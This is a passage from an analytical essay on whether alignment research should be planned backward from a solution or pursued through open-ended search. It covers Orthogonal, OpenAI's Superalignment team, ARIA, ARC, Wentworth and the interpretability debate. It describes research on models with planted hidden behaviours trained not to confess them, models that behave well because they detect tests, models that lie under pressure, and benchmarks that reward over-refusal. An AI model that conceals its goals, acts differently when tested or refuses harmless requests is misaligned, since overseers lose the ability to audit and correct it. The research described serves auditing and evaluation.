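Defenders of Campbell can reply that foresight itself comes from earlier trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues this on the grounds that people remember what worked and use it to guide later attempts. That may be right about where knowledge comes from, but it also implies that people who have the knowledge can plan with it. Campbell himself seems to have allowed for this, since *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* notes that he included rules of thumb, along with blind trials, among the ways limited beings learn.

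Even a little foresight makes a large difference over several steps. In the earlier example, a scientist who can rule out half of the ten options at each step has 5⁶, or 15,625, paths left instead of a million. But if only one path is correct, and each round has a 10% chance of discarding the correct option, that path survives all six rounds only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Scientists who rule out options because they don't look much like the goal will probably make this mistake more often than those who understand what causes what.

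### Counting the links

How much backward reasoning can help with a goal depends on how many of the steps leading to it people can already fill in. A planner can find out by writing down the steps and asking, for each one, whether anyone can state what it has to do precisely enough to recognise it, and whether anyone can check today that it would supply what the next step needs.

Cayley's work on flight in the early 1800s shows what the answers might look like.

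| What powered flight required | Could Cayley state it? | Could he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed wing that supports the weight | Yes | Yes, with models and gliders |
| An engine with enough power for its weight | Yes | Partly, by estimating the power needed |
| A way for the pilot to correct sideways roll | No | No |

Cayley had no suitable engine, and his experiments with gunpowder and hot air didn't produce one. But he knew what he was looking for, and so did the people who eventually adapted the petrol engine, which others had developed for factories and road vehicles. Roll control was a more serious gap because it was not on his list. He had thought about how to make a glider stable, but it was the Wright brothers, around 1899, who made controlling roll central to the problem. In 1810 the test would have shown two links in reasonable order and would not have revealed the third.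 So a low count is a good reason to distrust a plan, but a full count is weaker evidence for it.

The position of the missing steps matters as well as their number. If the missing step is close to what people can already do, as the engine was, the later steps determine what it must achieve, and researchers can look widely for anything that fits. If nobody can describe the step just before the goal, researchers have nothing to derive the earlier steps from, and those who work on them are guessing that they will be relevant.

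## Alignment research planned backward from a solution

Some alignment researchers choose what to work on by imagining how the problem gets solved and asking what that would require. Three organisations published such plans in 2023 and 2024: a small research group called Orthogonal, the AI company OpenAI, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. By late 2026, OpenAI had disbanded its team, ARIA had rewritten most of its plan, and Orthogonal had published the mathematics for only the first half of its plan.

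### Orthogonal's formal goal

Orthogonal calls backchaining a core part of its approach. In a plan from May 2023, it describes this as finding an "at least remotely plausible story" in which the world avoids disaster from AI, then thinking about how to get there. Orthogonal's own story is roughly as follows, from the end state back to present work.

1. An AI far more capable than people makes the world safe from other dangerous AI.
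2. To do this safely, it must pursue a goal that people chose, and keep pursuing it while it improves itself.
3. Its concepts may change as it learns, so the goal can't rely on them. People must state the goal entirely in mathematics.
4. The mathematics has to capture what people value without defining "person" or "happiness", which nobody knows how to do.
5. The task for now is to define, in mathematics, a particular piece of data in the world and a person's influence on it.

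Orthogonal's candidate for the goal is QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval. A person receives a question as a distinctive block of data, thinks about it for a while and stores an answer. The formula defines the answer the person would have stored if the question had been different. Linking many of these imagined exchanges together would amount to a long period of reflection on what the AI should do.

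Orthogonal plans this way mainly because it considers alignment "a very narrow target". Undirected research, like any search that spreads evenly, would almost never hit a target that small. That is a good reason to aim if one can tell where the target is, but aiming carefully won't help if the chain above contains a wrong step.

Orthogonal also used backchaining to decide what to ignore. It said questions such as "what does GPT4 want?" were confusing because they were the wrong things to think about. One reader replied that such questions keep researchers grounded in reality, and another objected to the focus on goals altogether, citing research on open-endedness. A third asked for a test on an easier problem, such as getting an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. Orthogonal answered that diamonds would be harder, because someone would have to define a diamond in terms of physics that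 the AI might later revise, whereas QACI only has to identify a block of data.

Tamsin Leake, who founded the group in April 2023, hoped for significant progress within months to years. Leake, who posts as carado, later published a full mathematical statement of QACI with Julia Persson. The other half of the plan was to design an AI that pursues a given formal goal. Nobody has built one, so no experiment can check whether pursuing QACI would lead to good results.

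Orthogonal doesn't rank ideas by how much they resemble a solution, so the maze experiments don't count against it. It still has to answer the separate claim that nobody can foresee the steps to a distant discovery. Leake was not confident on this point, and expected the plan to succeed in fewer than half of possible futures, perhaps fewer than a tenth.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

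The plan left most of the alignment research to AI. Aligning a superhuman system would take far more research than people could do in time, so the team wanted an automated researcher about as good as a human one, and OpenAI could then run many copies of it. To trust it, people would need a way to train it on work they could not fully judge, a way to check the result, and a test of those checks on deliberately misaligned models. For the time being, the team would try each of these on existing models.

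One experiment, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2023, used a weak model to supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. A model at about the level of GPT-2 labelled the training data, mistakes included, and GPT-4 learned from the labels. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this training closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

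Here the ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 84% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 80%. With a modified training method, GPT-4 came close to that figure on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment needs.

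Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members elsewhere, and Leike went on to similar work at Anthropic. The four-year plan had run for less than a year, and the reasons it ended give little evidence about whether the chain was sound.

If AI does the research, people don't have to foresee the steps to alignment themselves, but they still have to judge the AI's work to train it. If people often fail to recognise stepping stones, as Stanley and Lehman believe, they will reward the AI for research that merely looks like progress. The team treated the difficulty of judging such work as its central problem, but it mostly meant spotting errors, which is a different skill from recognising a correct result that will matter later.

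### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad. In an earlier proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad started from the end state and asked what kind of AI system could help end the period of greatest danger without creating worse risks. According to *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by other researchers, the plan assumed that existing ways of aligning models would not be enough.

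ARIA's version relied on a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI's output through only with a proof that it is safe. Suppose an AI designs a controller for a power grid. Engineers supply a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement, for example that the controller may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout. If that chance is 1% without the controller, the AI must prove that the controller keeps it at or below 1.1%. A small program then checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which may be extremely hard, so people need to trust only the checker, the model of the grid and the requirement.

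The programme was to build the tools, use them to train a specialised AI system, and demonstrate the result in industry. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) adds proposals for international cooperation, including joint funding and information-sharing. Most of this plan had changed by mid-2026.

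| Step in the original plan, from the end state back | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| International agreement to use gatekeepers | ARIA thinks timely agreement has become less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead |
| Demonstrations in areas such as power grids and supply chains | ARIA cancelled the second round and moved its main focus to cybersecurity |
| A specialised AI system that can use the tools | ARIA cancelled the project and expects general AI models to do this |
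| Tools for writing models and requirements and checking proofs | Work continues, with a wider scope and more money |

ARIA dropped the specialised AI system first. In its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, it had planned for a team to work on the system from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad writes that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought the necessary abilities would soon arrive by default, and that ARIA would probably have found no applicant worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

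The demonstrations lost their purpose for another reason. They were meant to show a safer way to release AI than as a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that companies might keep the most dangerous systems off the open market. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, describes that assumption as falsified. Nora Ammann has since replaced davidad as director, and he is now an adviser. The programme has £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

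The steps that failed depended on what AI companies and governments would do. The tools survived because they were useful for other approaches too. One early idea for a demonstration is a firewall proven to work as specified, which would protect power and water systems whether or not anyone adopts gatekeepers. In the new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann predicts that other people will build the most important applications after the programme ends. This is close to Stanley and Lehman's view of what a stepping stone is for.

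Stanley and Lehman could also point out that companies with other aims produced the AI system ARIA had planned to pay for. But the programme's plan stated its assumptions clearly enough for ARIA to notice when they failed, and ARIA dropped them with two years left. Stanley and Lehman's argument is a much bigger problem for planners who commit to a whole chain of steps than for those who revise it and begin with the parts that several routes need.

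### A story about the problem or about the solution

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, defended planning in an online discussion in 2020. In his experience, the people who do the best work on AI safety can usually explain how it fits into a complete picture of what needs doing. He gave Nate Soares and Paul Christiano as examples. He thought researchers needed to persuade only themselves of this picture.

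Shlegeris's position is more moderate than it first sounds, because he separates the reasons for choosing a problem from the reasons for choosing a solution. A researcher may have excellent reasons to want to detect when an AI is lying but no idea which method will work. He thinks it is much easier to pick an unusually important problem than an unusually effective way of solving it. He also thinks good plans include playing with exciting ideas and learning subjects on a hunch, and says he does both.

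The evidence for his main claim is thin. He was reporting an impression, and if he rates research partly by how clearly it connects to a solution, researchers who can explain the connection will rank highest. He said he would love to see a good study of historical examples.

He also made an exception for the Riemann hypothesis, writing that to maximise his chance of proving it, he would probably try some crazy plan based on his own odd strengths and the field's blind spots. He thought alignment was different because fewer people were working on it and the mathematics was easier. If alignment turns out to be just as hard, then by his reasoning, stranger approaches would make more sense.

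The novelty search experiments provide no evidence against choosing an important problem and then exploring freely. But Shlegeris does have to answer the book's stronger advice that individuals should give up ambitious objectives, although that advice is weakly supported.

### Rejecting ideas on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, uses the imagined end state to screen ideas. Its researchers propose a training algorithm, then look for a plausible story in which it eventually fails as AI systems grow more capable. If they find one, they are not satisfied with the algorithm. This lets them rule out most ideas without writing any code.

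ARC acknowledges that its approach may completely miss methods that work because of some helpful structure in real AI models. Such a method can have a plausible failure story but never fail in practice.

The filter resembles minimal-criteria novelty search, which has nothing to guide it while every candidate fails. ARC does have some guidance, because a failure story explains what went wrong and so suggests what to try next. ARC is now working on formal explanations of how neural networks behave, which might reveal when an unfamiliar input is about to make a model act abnormally.

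ARC has to answer the stepping-stones argument against discarding algorithms that would fail in a superhuman system. Such an algorithm might still teach researchers something essential if they built it. They do no harm by rejecting it as a solution, but they might do harm by refusing to learn anything more from it.

### Streetlighting

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that most alignment researchers have drifted towards problems that are easy to work on. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

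Two imaginary newcomers illustrate how this happens. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors give people a false picture. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on an easier problem and gets modest results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

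This can change a field even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 100 researchers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 40% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have results to show, and everyone else leaves. After three years, about six people are left on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one, so nearly 90% of the field works on the easy problem, regardless of which problem matters more.

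Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly sees the hard part of Alice's problem, can't see how to start on it, and goes back to something manageable. She then finds a justification, such as that partial progress will help or that future AI systems will handle the rest.

This is very close to Lehman and Stanley's account of the maze. Visible results serve as the measure of progress, and selecting for them fills the field with people in dead ends. But Wentworth wants researchers to identify the bottleneck and attack it directly, whereas Stanley and Lehman would have them stop aiming at it. He therefore has to answer the claim that nobody can tell in advance which problem is the bottleneck.

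He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy, though he accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, who in his experience see footholds where others see none. That may be true, but being able to start on a problem doesn't show that the work will lead to a solution. Physicists may see footholds wherever physics applies, and choosing problems on that basis would also be streetlighting.

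Wentworth's own research plan is less narrow than this suggests. In *The Plan*, from 2021, he argues that researchers can't yet improve alignment by repeated testing because they don't know what to measure. He compares this to trying to reach the Moon by improving a glider's range, which would never work. He chose to study abstraction, meaning how a mind or a machine summarises a complicated world in concepts such as "tree". He expected this to allow progress on many questions about AI, including some he had not thought of. Like ARIA's tools, understanding abstraction seems to be a step shared by many routes to a solution.

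He also gave himself a better than even chance of solving the problem in time, and expected the field to agree on its basic questions and methods within about five years. By the end of 2024 he wrote that his hope of such agreement was basically dead. He blamed the way the field recruits, though we would also expect slow progress if the route was harder to foresee than he thought.

### Neglected approaches

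AE Studio, a software consultancy that funds research with its profits, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the field's immaturity. In late 2023 it argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and that the dominant ones might be local maxima, like the dead ends in the maze. It therefore planned to try many neglected ideas, and its list of ten included copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, using brain-computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable, and lobbying governments to fund the field.

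AE Studio's argument, as stated, rests only on a "nonzero probability" that the leading approaches are stuck. That is too weak, because any approach might be stuck, including the neglected ones. AE Studio would need to show that a neglected idea is likely enough to work, and easy enough to test, that another researcher would be more useful working on it than on a popular one.

By 2025 about 15 people were working on the programme full-time, according to Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, which lists three papers. One presents a method intended to make AI models more honest by making them represent themselves and others in similar ways. The programme now favours methods that improve both a model's alignment and its capabilities. Companies would have good reason to adopt such methods, but this criterion is much stricter than neglect and would exclude any stepping stone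 that makes a model safer and slightly less capable.

AE Studio accepts the stepping-stones argument for a whole field, so it has to deal with the kind of useless novelty that made the search fail in the open maze. It relies on expert reviewers to judge which neglected ideas are plausible. Like novelty search, a field that tries many things also needs a record of what it has tried. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 survey, describes a field with no common knowledge of which projects people had abandoned or why.

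### Curiosity, planners and Hayekians

Some people in the field argue that when researchers see no clear way to succeed, they should follow their curiosity until they find one. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who could not work on anything important, decided to play with physics problems for fun, and became productive again. Worrying too much about whether research is useful can stop people from doing any.

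Curiosity can also lead a whole field into streetlighting, even when no plan or funder pushes it there. On this account, virologists were curious about whatever they could study with their molecular tools and took less interest in how viruses spread through the air, which mattered more in a pandemic. Some of their experiments were also dangerous. One proposed compromise is to fund harmless curiosity-driven research freely but ask for a specific justification when research could make pathogens or AI systems more dangerous.

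The discussion Shlegeris joined in 2020 gave the disagreement a name, "planners versus Hayekians". The second term refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. One participant compared research to building a castle with unfamiliar materials. Planners start with the top of the tower and ask what could go directly beneath it, while Hayekians lay solid foundations and add whatever floors they can.

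The label confuses the direction of reasoning with who decides. Hayek's argument was about who decides, and no central authority runs alignment research. Orthogonal, ARC and Wentworth each made their own plans, so a Hayekian should welcome all three. Similarly, the stepping-stones argument is stronger against a shared objective for a field than against individual ones. The castle metaphor is about direction, and Wentworth fits both descriptions because he reasoned down from the top of the tower to decide which foundations to lay.

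As Picbreeder illustrated, people who rely on curiosity can't choose what they will find. Alignment researchers can accept that only if many different discoveries would help them.

### The argument over interpretability

Interpretability researchers had to choose between these approaches. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts, and its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network completely. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that the most ambitious version was probably dead. His team explained its change of direction on 1 December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

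The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that translate the activity inside a language model into a short list of active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the original activity and how few features they used. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a better score meant for understanding the model. It learned more by testing predictions. For example, it had expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not.

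The team now recommends connecting each project to a distant goal through two intermediate ones. Suppose the distant goal is to catch an AI that is secretly working against its developers. A nearer goal, which the team calls a North Star, would be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Those systems don't exist yet, so researchers also need a proxy task they can try today, such as training a model to have a secret goal and asking colleagues who haven't been told the goal to find it. If success on that task wouldn't convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star, they should choose a different task.

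This approach backchains only until it reaches something testable. The team describes a North Star as a stepping-stone goal and believes that long-term progress usually consists of such steps. Stanley and Lehman would reply that a proxy can be deceptive. Google DeepMind accepts that researchers who push too hard on a proxy task will learn its quirks instead of solving the problem. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic reply, treats this as the approach's main risk.

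The team lets researchers pick a promising setting and explore it freely for about two weeks. They then look for a task that would show whether they have learned anything real, and if they can't find one, they may extend the time once. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The researchers guessed that the original model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. In a test they had not planned when they began, they had the original model write the answers while the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

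Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how early a good idea shows promise. Suppose one direction in ten is fruitful, and a fruitful one has a 20% chance of showing an encouraging sign in any two-week period. After four weeks without a sign, the chance that a direction is fruitful has fallen from 10% to about 6.6%, so a new one is more likely to succeed. But if fruitful directions never show anything before the eighth week, four weeks without a sign is no evidence against a direction, and someone who always stops then will miss every fruitful one. The stepping-stones argument implies that the most important discoveries are often this slow to show promise.

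Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It describes a successful Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, that works with fewer limits. Lindsey's team helped to assess a model that behaved well in safety tests partly because it detected that they were tests. The project began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they altered the model's internal activity so that it treated the tests as ordinary use. In a related project on the character that a chatbot adopts, researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found anything. Google DeepMind attributes the team's success to excellent judgement and early access to new models, which few other researchers have.

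Within days, Leo Gao replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work, partly because understanding makes it easier to tell what is really going on inside a model. Gao also thinks the field has made plenty of progress. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their connections fixed at zero, then removed everything a model didn't need for a given simple task. The remaining circuits were small, and many of their parts corresponded to recognisable concepts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that larger models with fewer active connections were more capable and easier to explain.

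Gao therefore also has a measure of progress, which is how small a circuit can be in a model of a given ability. He has to show that progress on this measure leads to understanding the models people use, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the largest ones. A 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suggests that special training may not always be necessary. It found that about 100 neurons were enough to control an ordinary model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, although grammar is very different from hidden goals.

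Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, made the objection closest to Stanley and Lehman's. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This is a good objection to demanding a practical payoff, but it doesn't show that Newton and Darwin lacked goals, since each was trying to explain something in particular. Rohin Shah, who also works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that some people believe these can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Someone who agreed with Shah held that belief and did not expect anything to "solve" alignment. If they are right, much of the field is not pursuing what Stanley and Lehman call an ambitious objective, so their argument applies less to it.

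Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that curiosity had also driven most of the AI progress that now worries alignment researchers. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, rejects combining the two approaches, arguing that a measurable target ends up crowding out understanding. It advises researchers to commit to one or the other.

The two camps disagree more about what the next researcher should do than about what the field should contain. Google DeepMind regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but thinks curiosity already attracts too many people. It admits it is hard to tell how many of them are really working on the ambitious goal.

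## How the search for an alignment solution differs from the maze

Novelty search beat the objective in the hard maze under particular conditions, and alignment research shares only some of them.

| | Hard maze | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Distance to the exit, which misled the search | Benchmark scores, many of which track something else |
| Target | Any stopping point within 5 units of the exit | Any method that keeps very capable AI systems doing what people intend |
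| Test of success | Exact | Fallible, and weakest for the most capable systems |
| Time limit | 250,000 evaluations for either method | Unknown |
| Failed attempts | Harmless | May make AI more capable |
| Cost of a trial | One short simulation | From a few dollars to years of work |

### Misleading measures

Alignment researchers often judge progress by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 capability tests into a single score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are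 unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising superhuman AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
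| GPQA | Hard science questions, also for research on supervision | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so by this standard the first five benchmarks barely differ from capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company can raise its score on these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

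When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, its scores are hard to interpret, because nobody can tell how much of a rise came from safety research. The benchmark may still be good, since companies with the most capable models may also put the most work into safety. In that case, even a perfect measure of safety would track capability.

These measures are deceptive, rather than just uninformative, if they lead researchers to discard something they need. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this could happen by separating accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether the model states what it believes). Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models with high scores on truthfulness benchmarks showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. A developer who kept the model with the best truthfulness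 score could therefore reject a more honest one, much as the fitness function rejected robots on the open route.

Later studies differ on how closely safety follows capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' capability and how well they avoided harmful actions. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on most of the others, and a single general factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Among the 19 models rated on an independent capability index, this factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variation.

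Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measures. *PropensityBench* measured capability with a public ranking in which users vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues had classified an earlier version of the same ranking as an alignment benchmark.

A more basic problem is that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found when they compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Accuracy on one widely used bias test correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it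 reasons badly.

The same study gives a real example of a dead end. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly at accepting harmless ones, so selecting for refusal alone would lead towards a model that refuses everything. R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, has a similar flaw. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690 on its main score. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

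This evidence supports Stanley and Lehman's warning about measures of progress and is the strongest part of the comparison with the maze. It gives much less support to their remedy. Wang and colleagues note that a different formula giving equal weight to safe and unsafe records reduces the score for always answering "unsafe" to 0.5, the same as guessing. Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks whose scores do not rise with capability. Both proposals improve the objective without abandoning it.

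Ren and colleagues also criticise backchaining, which means reasoning backward from large risks to specific research problems. They say alignment theory works this way, give training on human preferences as an example, and conclude that it is a counterproductive way to choose research. Their correlations show that this reasoning often led to a poor benchmark, but they aren't evidence against plans that use no benchmark, such as ARC's method of rejecting ideas on paper.

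Their more direct evidence is that it was hard to predict by argument which benchmarks would track capability. Similar arguments seemed to apply to older and newer tests of resistance to attack, but one older test had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the newer ones had negative correlations. Researchers who reason backward to a measure therefore need to check what it measures before they spend years improving it.

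### A particular target

Picbreeder's users found striking images but couldn't choose them in advance, and alignment researchers need a particular result, so they cannot settle for whatever discovery turns up. But the maze also had a particular target, and novelty search reached it. An enormous number of different networks could reach the exit, whereas the Skull was one exact picture. Like reaching the exit, alignment is a result, so many different methods might achieve it.

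Research on a smaller problem supports this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on. The agents found several good methods with little in common. One method used a pattern of activity inside the strong model that separates true answers from false ones, and recovered 93% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Another estimated where the weak model was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels, recovering 78%. A third trained the strong model on only half the examples, chosen partly by whether similar examples had the same label, and recovered 75%.

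But fewer solutions remain as requirements are added. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on computer code. A full solution to alignment would have to meet many more requirements. Suppose a search produces 1,000 promising methods, of which a tenth would still work on much more capable systems, a tenth are cheap enough for companies to adopt, and a tenth would still work if an AI system tried to get round them. If these properties are independent, only about one method would have all three.

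Novelty search also needs the target to fill a reasonable share of the search space, which is why it nearly always failed once robots could leave the maze. Nobody knows what share of possible AI research leads to alignment, but a field can keep producing interesting results about AI indefinitely without addressing alignment. Many solutions would probably work, which makes open-ended search more promising than the failed attempts to reach the Skull suggest. But someone still needs a goal to keep the search in roughly the right area.

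### Recognising a solution

The maze experiments and the mathematical searches of 2026 had an exact test of success. Nobody has such a test for an AI system more capable than the people evaluating it. The system might do things they cannot judge, or behave well only because it has detected that they are testing it.

Researchers can study part of this problem by planting a flaw in a model and having someone else look for it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

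The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied passages, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the models' internal activity were less useful overall, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used a stronger method to train those models not to confess. Nobody knows which of these models a model with an accidental flaw would resemble.

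In most respects these audits were easier than the real problem. The investigator always had something to find, and it examined versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model far less capable than the systems that worry alignment researchers. But the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the question of how to rule out problems that an audit did not find, and even a much better success rate would not settle it. Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the failures are concentrated in certain behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

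A fallible test is a bigger problem for a wide search than for a narrow one. Suppose a test passes every method that works and 5% of those that don't. If one candidate in 1,000 works, the test will pass about 50 bad methods for every good one. If a planner has good reasons for each candidate, so that one in ten works, more than two thirds of the methods that pass will be good. The maze program could check tens of thousands of robots without this problem because its test made no mistakes.

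A supporter of open-ended search could point out that nobody has to recognise a complete solution yet. Researchers can check whether a method finds planted flaws, keep it if it does, and see where it leads. That is a good way to collect stepping stones. But people will eventually have to decide whether to trust a very capable system, and they may be unable to reverse a mistake.

This is probably the most important difference from the maze, and it gives researchers a strong reason to prefer methods whose success they can explain, even methods they found by accident. A method that only passes the available tests is much less reassuring when the search has tried thousands of others.

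### Working to a deadline

Lehman and Stanley gave both kinds of search the same number of evaluations, which served as a rough deadline, and novelty search usually solved the maze within it. A field may face a harder choice between a plan that will work either soon or not at all and an open-ended search that could take decades.

Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of success within five years and none after that. An open-ended search has a 60% chance of success over thirty years, at a constant rate. The chance that it has still not succeeded after thirty years is 0.4, so its chance of success within t years is

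1 − 0.4^(t/30)

This comes to about 14% in five years and 26% in ten. The open-ended search overtakes the plan after a little more than seven years.

A constant rate probably overstates the open-ended search's chance of early success. If a distant discovery depends on a series of stepping stones, as Stanley and Lehman believe, success is unlikely in the early years because the first few stones have to come before the rest. The last column below is for a search that needs three discoveries in order, all arriving at the same constant rate, again with a 60% chance of having all three within thirty years.

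| Time available | Plan | Open-ended search, constant rate | Open-ended search, three discoveries in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 10 years | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| 30 years | 20% | 60% | 60% |

When a solution requires three discoveries in order, the open-ended search takes about 15 years to overtake the plan. The more discoveries a solution requires, the worse open-ended search looks when time is short.

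Nobody knows how much time there is, and this uncertainty favors the open-ended search. Suppose the field has either five years or thirty. At a constant rate, the open-ended search is a better choice than the plan unless the shorter time is more than 87% likely, because its lead is so large if the field has thirty years. If it needs three discoveries in order, the threshold falls to 68%. Someone who thinks the shorter time is merely more likely than not should therefore still back the open-ended search.

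Stanley and Lehman could also reject the 20% chance of success given to the plan. If the plan follows a deceptive objective, its chance may be close to zero, and a shortage of time does not raise it. A deadline therefore favours planning only when there is evidence, besides the urgency itself, that the plan could work in time, for example if researchers can already check most of its steps.

### By-products that advance capability

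A robot that stops in the wrong corner of the maze does no damage, but a step towards alignment may also make AI systems more capable, and so leave people less time to find a solution.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements. It works in three steps.

1. A model produces pairs of answers, and people choose the one they prefer in each pair.
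2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). A lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.
3. The developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

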